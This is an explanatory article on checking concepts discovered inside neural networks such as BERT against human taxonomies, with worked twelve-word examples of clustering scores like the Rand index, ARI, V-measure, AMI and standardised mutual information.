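# Validating discovered model concepts against external human taxonomies

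## Discovered concepts and the label schemes they are compared with

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and nobody specifies in advance what those numbers should stand for. Interpretability research, which studies the inside of such networks, has produced methods that sort this activity into candidate concepts without a predefined list. These methods always return something, even on meaningless data. To find out whether the candidates correspond to anything, researchers often compare them with categories that people drew up for other purposes, such as parts of speech, word senses, emotion names or protein functions. Statisticians checked clusterings this way long before the approach was applied to neural networks.

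One example is a set of twelve English words, six naming animals (dog, cat, horse, cow, owl, crane) and six naming tools (hammer, wrench, pliers, chisel, saw, drill).

### Activations, clusters and features

A language model such as BERT processes text in pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token has a vector called its activation, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The activation depends on the sentence as well as the word, so "crane" has different activations in a sentence about a marsh and a sentence about a building site. Each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, where tokens that the model represents in similar ways lie close together.

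The older way to discover concepts is to cluster the points. In k-means, the researcher chooses a number k and places k centres. The researcher then assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Hierarchical clustering starts with each point in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Under Ward's criterion, each merge is the one that least increases the spread within clusters. The merges form a tree, which the researcher cuts at some height. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) cut the tree to get 1,000 clusters from about 210,000 tokens of news text, and found that BERT grouped land, sea and flying animals separately. Both methods produce a partition, in which each item belongs to exactly one cluster.

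Suppose clustering the twelve words gives three groups. The first contains dog, cat, horse, cow and owl; the second contains hammer, wrench, pliers and chisel; and the third contains saw, drill and crane.

A partition forces a choice that "horse" does not obviously call for, since a horse is an animal, a thing found on farms and a thing people ride. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes the need to choose. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, lightly simplified, the two steps are:

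z = σ(E(x − b))
x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E turns the activation into z, a list with one number for each feature. In the basic version, σ sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder D holds one direction per feature and sums them, weighted by z, to give the reconstruction x̂. The term b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of z. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero. The dictionary usually holds several times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

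"Horse" can activate an animal feature, a farm feature and a riding feature at once. Features also vary in strength, whereas most human categories are either present or absent, so comparing the two requires a cut-off. Klotz and colleagues count a feature as present whenever its value is above zero and deliberately ignore its magnitude.

### Why a probe is a different instrument

Unlike clustering or an ordinary SAE, a linear probe uses the labels "animal" and "tool". It is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. High accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

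It also leaves open whether the information has much to do with how the activations are organised. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two known quantities through a fixed random map and then into an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, as well as it did from a network that had learned the task. They then used the two quantities to predict the activations. At a width of 1,024 units, the quantities accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, and roughly 20 per cent in the random network.

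Clustering works on distances, so it responds mainly to whatever accounts for most of the variation. A probe might recover the difference between animals and tools from a faint direction that has no visible effect on the clusters. If the clusters do match that difference, they provide some evidence about how the space is organised, which probe accuracy alone does not. A failed probe, in turn, does not show that the difference is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so the structure was present but hard for a linear probe to find.

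Access to the labels also raises scores because it specifies which concepts to find. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training includes an extra term that pulls features towards a fixed list of concepts, such as the word "see" in the position of the verb. The ordinary SAEs matched the list less well, as one should expect. A lower score than a supervised method's is therefore not enough to show that a discovery method has failed.

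### Label schemes

A label scheme is a set of human categories assigned to the same items that the method grouped. If the categories nest, as "owl" does within "bird" and "bird" within "animal", the scheme is a taxonomy. For example, linguists devised the standard part-of-speech tags, and psychologists compiled word lists such as LIWC, which sorts vocabulary by psychological theme. Database curators record what proteins do, and crowd workers mark the colours and shapes of birds in photographs. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* notes that the scoring depends only on how the items are divided, so renaming "animal" and "tool" to A and B would not change the score.

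The label scheme has to be independent of the discovery method, or the comparison is partly circular. Dalvi and colleagues labeled their news text with part-of-speech tags and three other kinds of linguistic tag, using classifiers they had built on BERT, the model whose clusters they were checking. The classifiers learned from text that humans had tagged, so the comparison is still informative. But where BERT confuses two kinds of word, the tags and the clusters may both inherit the confusion and agree because of it. The team avoided this problem for LIWC and for WordNet, a database of word senses, by using the published lexicons directly.

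They also asked three annotators to name what the words in each of 279 clusters had in common, and the annotators found 243 of the clusters meaningful. But labels that people write while looking at a cluster cannot serve as an outside test of that cluster, because people are good at finding something that a group of words shares.

Even an independent scheme may be wrong in places. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators scored 0.61 on whether a cluster was meaningful and 0.64 on whether two neighbouring clusters made sense together. Such values are conventionally considered substantial, but the annotators still disagreed in some cases. Other errors come from how the scheme was built. For example, a word list that puts "crane" under birds will mislabel every construction crane. When labels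 contain mistakes like these, a method that found exactly the right concepts would still score below 1.

### Internal and external validation

Comparing clusters with labels is external validation, while internal validation uses only the activations and the grouping. The most common internal measure is the silhouette. *SPINEX-Clustering* (2024) defines a point's silhouette as (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. If "owl" is a mean distance of 2 from the other animals in its cluster and 5 from the nearest other cluster, a group of tools, its silhouette is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. Silhouettes range from −1 to 1. According to *Evaluating and Validating Cluster Results* (2020), a value near 0 means the point is on the border between two clusters, and a negative value is a sign that it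 may be in the wrong one.

Another internal check is stability, meaning whether the method finds the same concepts when it is run again from a different random seed. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across seeds, although broader groups of related features may be more consistent.

Internal checks need no labels, so labeling errors don't affect them, but they measure only properties of the clustering itself, such as whether the clusters are tight, well separated and consistent across runs. Clusters could meet all three criteria and still reflect a word's position in the sentence. Internal checks can also be unreliable. Dalvi and colleagues tried using the silhouette to choose the number of clusters, but it didn't work reliably, so they set the number by hand.

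### Scoring a match

External validation starts from a contingency table, which counts how many items fall in each pairing of a cluster with a category. For the twelve words it looks like this:

| Cluster | Animal | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, horse, cow, owl | 5 | 0 |
| hammer, wrench, pliers, chisel | 0 | 4 |
| saw, drill, crane | 1 | 2 |

Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, separate two things one might want from such a table. Homogeneity is the degree to which each cluster holds members of one category only, and completeness the degree to which each category stays within one cluster. They measure both with entropy, the average uncertainty about an item's group, in bits. Writing C for the categories and K for the clusters:

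homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K)/H(C)
completeness = 1 − H(K|C)/H(K)

With six animals and six tools, H(C) is 1 bit. The first two clusters each contain a single category and the third is mixed, so knowing the cluster leaves an average uncertainty of 0.23 bits about the category, and homogeneity is 0.77. Completeness is only 0.50, mostly because the tools are spread over two clusters.

Homogeneity and completeness trade off against each other. A single cluster containing all twelve words has a completeness of 1 but a homogeneity of 0. If each word gets its own cluster, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 0.28, even though the method has found no structure. Neither score corrects for the agreement that a random grouping would reach, but the adjusted Rand index and adjusted mutual information do.

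Overlapping features do not form a partition, so researchers usually score each feature separately against one category. For example, they might score a feature that fires on dog, cat, horse, cow and saw against the category "animal".

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the feature's words that are animals | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Recall | share of the animals on which the feature fires | 4/6 = 0.67 |
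| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | words in both sets, divided by words in either | 4/7 = 0.57 |

For a single feature and a single category, F1 and IoU can each be computed from the other, since F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). They therefore always rank candidate features for a category in the same order. The rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over many categories.

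F1 can be extended to a whole clustering by pairing each category with its best-matching cluster and averaging the scores. Rosenberg and Hirschberg object that this ignores everything outside the matched parts. They show two clusterings with the same F-measure, although one clearly groups the unmatched items better. Their own combined score, the V-measure, is 0.14 for one and 0.39 for the other. Stanford NLP describes another method, which counts pairs of items instead of pairing clusters with categories. In the example, 19 pairs of words share a cluster and 17 of those also share a category, so precision over pairs is 17/19, or 0.89. In total, 30 pairs share a category, so recall over pairs is 17/30, or 0.57.

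### From a match to a concept

These numbers are usually used to argue that because the clusters match the labels, the method found the model's real concepts. That conclusion is much stronger than the premise. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" and add that it need not have a natural human description. They require a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and also to be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes what the model does. A matching score is evidence only about the first requirement.

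Several different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations about equally well, which is known as the identifiability problem. If one of them matches the human labels, that does not show that the others are wrong or that the model contains one true set of features.

A discovered concept can score highly against a label it does not represent. If every sentence with an animal word came from a children's story and every sentence with a tool word came from a repair manual, a clustering by genre would match the labels "animal" and "tool" perfectly and score 1, even though it captured neither concept. Klotz and colleagues raise the same worry about images, where a feature may track the background or an object that often appears alongside the labelled one. To test for this, they change one attribute at a time and check whether the matched features respond.

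A real concept can also score low. The cluster of saw, drill and crane lowers homogeneity in the table above, but if the sentences came from building sites, the grouping is sensible and the label on "crane" is wrong. An SAE's general animal feature may fail to fire on "horse" because a narrower feature fires instead (absorption), which lowers the general feature's recall even though the model represents horses as animals. Clusters that are finer than the labels can also score low. Dalvi and colleagues found two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers in BERT, one of percentages and one of sums of money. Part-of-speech tagging gives both the same tag, cardinal number, so the split lowers completeness against that scheme even though the distinction is meaningful.

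## How agreement is scored and corrected for chance

BERT puts percentages and sums of money in separate clusters, which lowers completeness. It is not obvious how much a sensible split like this should lower an overall score, or how high a meaningless grouping can score by chance. Both depend on the formula, and the common formulas give different scores even for a set of a dozen words.

This example uses twelve words in three classes of four: birds (owl, crane, robin, heron), fish (trout, salmon, cod, tuna) and tools (hammer, wrench, saw, drill). Here are five ways to cluster them.

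| Clustering | Clusters |
|---|---|
| A: animals and tools | the eight birds and fish; the four tools |
| B: six pure pairs | owl, crane; robin, heron; trout, salmon; cod, tuna; hammer, wrench; saw, drill |
| C: four mixed triples | owl, trout, hammer; crane, salmon, wrench; robin, cod, saw; heron, tuna, drill |
| D: singletons | each word alone |
| E: one cluster | all twelve words together |

A is coarser than the labels and B is finer, but both are consistent with them. C splits the labeled categories and groups parts of different ones together. D and E are trivial because anyone could produce them without looking at the activations.

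### Counting pairs

Clusters come without names, so there is no direct way to ask whether "owl" received the right label. One can ask whether "owl" and "crane" ended up together. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, reduce the comparison to four counts:

N = all pairs of items (here 12 × 11 / 2 = 66)
P = pairs in the same class (here 6 for each class, so 18)
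Q = pairs in the same cluster
T = pairs in the same class and the same cluster

The Rand index, which W. M. Rand proposed in 1971, is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree. They agree on the T pairs that both put together. They also agree on the pairs that both keep apart, of which there are N − P − Q + T. So:

Rand = (N − P − Q + 2T)/N

In A, the animal cluster contains 28 pairs and the tool cluster 6, so Q is 34. Every same-class pair stays together, so T is 18. The Rand index is (66 − 18 − 34 + 36)/66 = 50/66, or 0.76. B scores 0.82, C 0.55, D 0.73 and E 0.27.

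C scores above 0.5 even though it puts no two words from the same class together. Of the 66 pairs, 48 belong in different classes, and small clusters separate most of those whatever the words mean. The effect grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 large classes of equal size, about 99.9 per cent of pairs belong in different classes, so putting every word in its own cluster would score about 0.999.

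The pair F-score avoids this by ignoring the pairs that both groupings keep apart. It is the harmonic mean of pair precision, T/Q, and pair recall, T/P, which simplifies to 2T/(P + Q). A now scores 0.69, B 0.50, and C and D both 0. But the pair F-score gives one big cluster too high a score, as the Rand index did with singletons. E, the single cluster, scores 2 × 18/(18 + 66) = 0.43, nearly as much as the six pure pairs in B.

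### Subtracting chance

A raw score is hard to read without knowing what a random grouping would have scored. Rabbany and Zaïane (2014), in *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities*, give the example of an agreement of 0.7, which is weak if chance alone gives 0.6 and strong if chance gives 0.2. The usual correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1:

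adjusted index = (index − expected index)/(maximum index − expected index)

With a maximum of 1, their 0.7 becomes 0.25 in the first case and 0.625 in the second.

The expected index depends on the null model, which defines what "random" means. The standard choice is the permutation model, which keeps the number and sizes of the clusters and classes fixed and randomly reassigns the words among them. For A, this amounts to randomly splitting the twelve words into a group of eight and a group of four. Some other null models let the number of clusters vary. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) warn in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* that the model has to suit the context.

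Shuffling leaves N, P and Q unchanged, so only T varies, and its average is easy to find. Of the N pairs of places, Q lie within a single cluster. After a random shuffle, any particular pair of words is equally likely to occupy any pair of places, so it shares a cluster with probability Q/N. There are P same-class pairs, and the expected number of them that share a cluster is therefore:

expected T = PQ/N

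For A this is 18 × 34/66 = 9.27. The real clustering keeps 18 same-class pairs together, about twice as many as chance.

The remaining ingredient is the maximum. The Rand index equals 1 when T = (P + Q)/2, as one can check by substituting into the formula. Since the index is a straight-line function of T once P and Q are fixed, correcting the index gives the same result as correcting T itself:

ARI = (T − PQ/N)/((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

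This is the adjusted Rand index, which Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie introduced in 1985. For A, the index is (18 − 9.27)/(26 − 9.27) = 0.52.

| Clustering | Q | T | Expected T | (P + Q)/2 | Rand | Pair F | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: animals and tools | 34 | 18 | 9.27 | 26 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| B: six pure pairs | 6 | 6 | 1.64 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| C: four mixed triples | 12 | 0 | 3.27 | 15 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.28 |
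| D: singletons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| E: one cluster | 66 | 18 | 18 | 42 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0 |

D and E both fall to exactly 0 because every shuffle gives the same T when each word is in its own group or all the words are in one group.

Correcting the pair F-score for chance also gives the ARI. Like the Rand index, the pair F-score is a linear function of T when P and Q are fixed, and it reaches 1 at the same value of T. The two scores err in opposite directions on trivial clusterings, but they become identical after correction, as Warrens and van der Hoef note for a wider group of pair-counting scores.

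### Why Cohen's kappa needs matched labels

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, has the same form. Its raw index is the share of items that both annotators label the same way, and its expected value is the share they would label the same way by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa only makes sense if both annotators choose from the same list of labels.

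A clustering has no such list. If a method groups birds, fish and tools perfectly but numbers the clusters 2, 3 and 1, while the classes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, no word's cluster number matches its class number. Chance agreement is 1/3, so this perfect clustering gets a kappa of (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5. For the same reason, Gagolewski (2024), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, calls it a mistake to score clusterings with ordinary classification accuracy. One remedy is to pair clusters with classes in the way that gives the most matches, but Gagolewski points out that the lowest possible score then depends on the number of clusters.

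Comparing pairs avoids the problem because "together" and "apart" mean the same thing in both groupings. Kappa does work on pairs, and Warrens (2008) showed in *On the Equivalence of Cohen’s Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* that it then equals the ARI. In A, the groupings agree on 50 of the 66 pairs, or 0.758. The classes put 18 pairs together and 48 apart, and the clusters put 34 together and 32 apart, so the agreement expected by chance is (18 × 34 + 48 × 32)/66², or 0.493. Kappa is (0.758 − 0.493)/(1 − 0.493) = 0.52, as before.

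### Shared information

A second family of scores starts from entropy. The three classes are equally common, so the uncertainty about a word's class, H(C), is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that disappears once the cluster is known:

I = H(C) − H(C|K)

In A, the words in the tool cluster are all tools, so their class is certain. A word in the animal cluster is equally likely to be a bird or a fish, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Eight of the twelve words are in the animal cluster, so H(C|K) is 8/12 × 1 = 0.667 bits, and I is 0.918 bits. Computing mutual information doesn't require matching cluster labels to class labels either.

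It also has no fixed maximum, which makes it awkward to compare across datasets. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides it by some average of the two entropies. The V-measure of Rosenberg and Hirschberg turns out to be one version of this. Homogeneity is the same as I/H(C), and completeness is I/H(K). Their harmonic mean is:

V = 2I/(H(C) + H(K))

which is mutual information divided by the mean entropy. Rosenberg and Hirschberg also allow a weight that favours one of the two components, but most comparisons leave them equal. For A, H(K) is 0.918 bits and V is 2 × 0.918/(1.585 + 0.918) = 0.73.

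V is 0.76 for B and 0 for C and E, where knowing the cluster gives no information about the class. The singletons get a fairly high V even though they group no words together, because each cluster completely identifies its word's class. I is therefore the full 1.585 bits, and V is 2 × 1.585/(1.585 + 3.585) = 0.61.

Random clusterings score higher on homogeneity and completeness as the number of clusters grows, which undermines comparisons between clusterings with different numbers of clusters. Rosenberg and Hirschberg argued that researchers can compare the scores across any clusterings because the formulas do not depend on the number of clusters. The formulas do apply to any clustering, but they do not correct the scores for chance.

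### Expected mutual information

The correction is the same as before, but the expected value takes more work. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, derived it under the permutation model. They began by writing mutual information as a sum over the cells of the contingency table. If a cluster of a words and a class of b words have m words in common, out of n words in all, that cell contributes:

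(m/n) × log₂(nm/(ab))

and an empty cell contributes nothing. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so there is no need to list every possible table. It is enough to know how often a single cell would contain each possible m. Filling a cluster at random means drawing a words from n, of which b belong to the class. The chance of drawing exactly m of those b is the hypergeometric probability, familiar from card games:

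Pr(m) = (b choose m) × (n − b choose a − m)/(n choose a)

The expected mutual information is then each possible contribution multiplied by its probability, summed over m and over all the cells.

This is easy to do by hand for the six pairs of B, because every cell combines a cluster of 2 with a class of 4.

| Words of the class in the pair | Probability | Contribution in bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
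| 0 | 28/66 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32/66 | (1/12) × log₂ 1.5 = 0.0487 | 0.0236 |
| 2 | 6/66 | (2/12) × log₂ 3 = 0.2642 | 0.0240 |

The 6 × 3 = 18 cells average 0.0476 bits each, so the expected mutual information is 0.858 bits. Pairing the words at random would therefore produce, on average, more than half of the 1.585 bits that B shares with the labels.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) puts this value into the general formula. With the mean entropy as the maximum, to match the V-measure:

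AMI = (I − expected I)/((H(C) + H(K))/2 − expected I)

For B, AMI is (1.585 − 0.858)/(2.085 − 0.858) = 0.59. For A, the cells differ in size, but the same sum gives an expected value of 0.159 bits, so AMI is (0.918 − 0.159)/(1.252 − 0.159) = 0.69.

| Clustering | H(K) | I | Expected I | V | Average V after shuffling | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: animals and tools | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
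| B: six pure pairs | 2.58 | 1.58 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| C: four mixed triples | 2.00 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| D: singletons | 3.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| E: one cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average V after shuffling rises from 0.13 with two clusters to 0.29 with four, 0.41 with six and 0.61 with twelve. A method could therefore appear to improve just by returning more clusters. This also explains why correcting for chance reverses the order of A and B. B leads on V and the Rand index, but A leads on AMI and ARI.

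Twelve words is a very small dataset, and the bias is weaker when clusters are large. Vinh and colleagues measured the bias by fixing a "true" clustering, generating 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters, and averaging the scores. NMI and the Rand index rose steadily with the number of clusters, and NMI rose most when there were few points per cluster. AMI and ARI stayed within about 0.006 of 0, even with only 30 points. The simulated clusterings did not have the fixed group sizes that the null model assumes, so the result also suggests that the correction still works under some departure from that model. *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, also warns that random labels can have an NMI well above 0 when there are too few items.

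The sum is slow to compute for large datasets. Lazarenko and Bonald (2021), in *Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information*, note that computing it takes time proportional to the number of items, whereas mutual information needs only the contingency table. Their faster version averages over shuffles that swap two items. They scored ten clustering algorithms on each of 79 benchmark datasets, and the two versions' rankings of the algorithms had a correlation above 0.95 on 65 of the datasets.

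### Why correct but nested answers lose points

A and B contain no mistakes, in the sense that every boundary either follows the labels or subdivides them, but the denominator keeps their corrected scores well below 1.

T can never exceed P or Q, since every pair counted in T is also counted in both. A has reached this limit, with T = P = 18. But the ARI scores T against a maximum of (P + Q)/2, which is 26 here, and no clustering with clusters of eight and four can reach that. Only a clustering identical to the labels, with P = Q = T, can score 1. AMI behaves the same way, because mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies, while the formula divides by a quantity based on their mean.

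Lazarenko and Bonald's synthetic test shows the resulting pattern on a larger scale. They divided 100 items into ten clusters of ten and compared this grouping with others whose cluster sizes ranged from 1 to 100. The unnormalised adjusted score was highest at size 10 and zero at both extremes. It had smaller peaks at 20, 30 and so on to 90, where the coarser clusters contained whole clusters of ten. A nested clustering therefore scores higher than one with clusters of similar size that cross the original boundaries, but lower than an exact match.

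Lippitt and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the ARI that removes the penalty by using the smaller of P and Q as the maximum, instead of their mean. It gives both A and B a score of 1. It would also give 1 to a clustering that put "owl" with "crane" and left each of the other ten words in its own cluster, because the single pair it joins is correct. The ordinary ARI gives that clustering 0.08. So the hierarchical version can show that two groupings are compatible, but it is a poor measure of how much structure a method has found.

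The choice of maximum matters even among the ordinary versions of AMI. Vinh and colleagues list several valid ones, including the geometric mean of the entropies, which they use in their main definition. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, went on to study the properties of the whole family. For A and B, the options give:

| Maximum used in AMI | A: animals and tools | B: six pure pairs |
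|---|---|---|
| smaller entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| arithmetic mean | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| larger entropy | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Version 0.22 of scikit-learn changed its default maximum for AMI from the larger entropy to the arithmetic mean of the two entropies, according to OCaml's *package sklearn*, which reproduces the library's documentation. The same clustering of the same data can therefore have an AMI of 0.53 in an older paper and 0.69 in a newer one. Two AMI values are comparable only if they were calculated with the same maximum.

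### Scores below zero

C scores −0.28 on the ARI and −0.41 on the AMI. One might expect scores of 0, because each of its clusters contains exactly one bird, one fish and one tool, so knowing an item's cluster gives no information about its class.

But a random clustering is rarely so evenly mixed. If someone dealt the twelve words at random into four groups of three, an average of 3.27 pairs from the same class, such as two birds or two fish, would share a group. C has no such pairs, and the chance of that happening at random is about 4 per cent. The corrected score is zero when the number of same-class pairs equals the random average, so a clustering with none scores below zero.

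A score that averages 0 under chance must sometimes be negative, because if some random clusterings score above 0, others must score below it. Gagolewski prefers a score whose minimum is 0, but acknowledges that this generally conflicts with a chance average of 0. He also reports a reviewer's reply that a minimum of 0 is only a convention.

A value slightly below 0 means agreement no better than chance. A strongly negative value such as C's is unusual, and the contingency table is worth checking because something has spread each class across the clusters more evenly than chance would. If the twelve words came from four stories, each with one bird, one fish and one tool, clustering by story would produce exactly C, and the clusters would reflect a real grouping that the labels leave out.

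### What a score of 0.5 means

Correcting for chance fixes two points on the scale, the average agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement. Warrens and van der Hoef observe that values between these points are generally hard to interpret, and the twelve-word example shows why.

Swapping one bird with one fish in a perfect clustering leaves four words in each cluster but puts two words in the wrong place. T falls from 18 to 12, the expected T is 18 × 18/66 = 4.91, and the ARI is 0.54. A has almost the same ARI, 0.52, although its only error is that it doesn't separate birds from fish. AMI differs more, at 0.57 for the swap and 0.69 for A, but neither ARI nor AMI shows which kind of error occurred. Homogeneity and completeness do show this, since both are 0.66 for the swap, while A has a homogeneity of 0.58 and a completeness of 1.

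The same error also lowers the ARI by different amounts in different datasets. With three classes of four words, merging birds with fish lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.52. With thirty classes of four, merging only those two would lower it to 0.96. An ARI of 0.5 therefore reflects very different amounts of error on a three-class scheme and a thirty-class scheme.

A result can have a higher corrected score than another even though its agreement is more likely to arise by chance. A has a higher ARI and AMI than B. But a random split into groups of eight and four would match the labels as well as A does once in 165 tries, while random pairs would match them as well as B does only once in 385.

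Large classes also have more influence on the score, because a class of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs and a class of 10 only 45. Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with 336 proteins from the bacterium E. coli, which biologists had sorted into eight classes by location in the cell. K-means divided the proteins into four clusters, and the pair counts they give yield an ARI of 0.73. Two thirds of the same-class pairs come from one class of 143 proteins, 137 of which landed in the same cluster. The two smallest classes have two proteins each, and the clustering split both, but this affects only 2 of the 15,202 same-class pairs.

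## Why corrected scores still favor many or few clusters

After correction for chance, random groupings score 0 on average, however many clusters they have. But researchers usually try several numbers of clusters, or several layers of a model, and report whichever result matches the labels best. The reported score can then be high by luck, and how high depends on how widely random groupings' scores spread around 0.

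For the twelve words from before (four birds, four fish and four tools), we can calculate the spread exactly by listing every way to divide them into groups of given sizes.

| Random grouping | Mean ARI | Standard deviation | Share with ARI above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a group of eight and a group of four | 0 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| four groups of three | 0 | 0.13 | 7.9% |
| six pairs | 0 | 0.11 | 6.5% |
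| twelve singletons | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If a researcher treats any ARI above 0.2 as promising, randomly grouping twelve items into six pairs will produce false positives more than ten times as often as randomly splitting them into groups of eight and four.

### Dividing by the spread

Romano, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Standardized Mutual Information for Clustering Comparisons*, call this selection bias. When someone picks the best of many clusterings against one set of labels, mutual information tends to select those with more clusters, or those based on fewer data points. Subtracting the expected value does not fully cure this, so they also divide by the standard deviation under the permutation model:

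SMI = (I − expected I)/(standard deviation of I)

Standardised mutual information (SMI) is the number of standard deviations by which a clustering's mutual information exceeds the value expected by chance. SMI is 5.1 for clustering A, which separates animals from tools, and 3.8 for clustering B, which consists of the six pure pairs.

Romano and colleagues recommend it for comparing many clusterings when there are few items relative to the number of clusters. *FastAMI* (Klede, Schwinn and colleagues, 2023) gives their rule of thumb as more than three clusterings and fewer than five items per cell of the contingency table. B has 12 items in 18 cells, far fewer than five per cell. Large datasets can also have fewer than five. Comparing 210,000 tokens in 1,000 clusters with a scheme of 50 tags gives 4.2 tokens per cell.

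The running time of the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of items, so Klede and colleagues estimate the value by random sampling, which is practical for small and medium-sized datasets. They also found that Lazarenko and Bonald's fast version of AMI gives systematically lower values than the full AMI and can change how the clusterings rank.

SMI has no fixed maximum, and it grows with the size of the dataset even if the quality of the match stays the same, so it is closer to a significance test than to a measure of agreement. It also doesn't account for the shape of the distribution. A has a higher SMI than B, even though B's match is less likely to arise by chance.

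Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the risk from small samples in *TaxoBench*. They asked AI research agents to find and categorise the literature on a topic, then scored the categories against experts' taxonomies, using only the expert-cited papers that each agent had found. The agent with the highest ARI, 0.58, had found an average of 1.7 such papers per survey, while another that had found an average of 11.1 scored 0.40. With two papers, a grouping can only match the experts' completely or not at all, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher score of the agent that found fewer papers to the small sets.

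### How the labels set the direction of the bias

The uncorrected Rand index usually rises with the number of clusters, but *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices* (Lei, Bezdek and colleagues, 2016) showed that this trend can reverse when one class holds most of the items. The researchers divided 100,000 items at random into five classes and compared them with random clusterings of 2 to 15 clusters. The average Rand index rose steadily with the number of clusters. When they put 80 per cent of the items in one class, the average fell steadily.

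The reason is simple to derive. Let s be the chance that two random items share a class, and q the chance that they share a cluster. If the clusters have nothing to do with the labels, the two groupings agree on a pair when both put it together or both keep it apart:

expected Rand = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) = (1 − s) − q(1 − 2s)

Adding clusters lowers q. A smaller q raises the expected score when s is below one half and lowers it when s is above one half. In a large dataset, s is the sum of the squared class shares. With five equal classes, s is 0.2, so adding clusters raises the expected score. With one class holding 80 per cent of the items and four holding 5 per cent each, s is 0.65, so adding clusters lowers it. With two equal classes, s is one half, and the number of clusters does not affect the expected score.

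With five classes, four of them equal in size, the direction changes once the largest class holds about 68 per cent of the items. As the number of classes grows, the threshold approaches 71 per cent. A scheme that puts most items in a leftover class such as "other" could easily exceed this threshold.

Lei and colleagues found the same reversal in 5 of the 26 pair-counting scores they tested, the Rand index and four others that are functions of it. The ARI showed no preference in these tests, but in a further experiment with different candidate clusterings, its preference depended on the labels. It therefore may not be neutral when applied to the output of a real method.

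Class sizes also affect the choice between ARI and AMI. Klede and colleagues quote a 2016 guideline by Romano, Vinh, Bailey and Verspoor that recommends ARI when the classes are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unbalanced and some are small.

*Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (Lim, 2024) shows why with a constructed example of 1,024 items. Half belong to one class, a quarter to a second, and the rest to five small classes. Lim left the largest class untouched and randomly reassigned a growing share of the other items. The ARI diverged sharply from the four other scores tested. Shuffling all the labels outside the largest class among themselves destroys the other six classes, but the ARI is still 0.76, because most same-class pairs are in the intact class. The AMI is 0.48. In a search for concepts, where a rare category may matter as much as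 a common one, 0.76 is too high a score for a method that found one class out of seven.

### Other definitions of chance

So far, "random" has meant shuffling items among clusters of fixed sizes. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object that many clustering methods do not work under that constraint. In k-means, for example, the researcher fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes. They compare three null models:

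- **Fixed sizes:** the permutation model.
- **Fixed number:** every partition into the same number of clusters is equally likely.
- **All clusterings:** every partition of the items is equally likely, from one cluster to all singletons.

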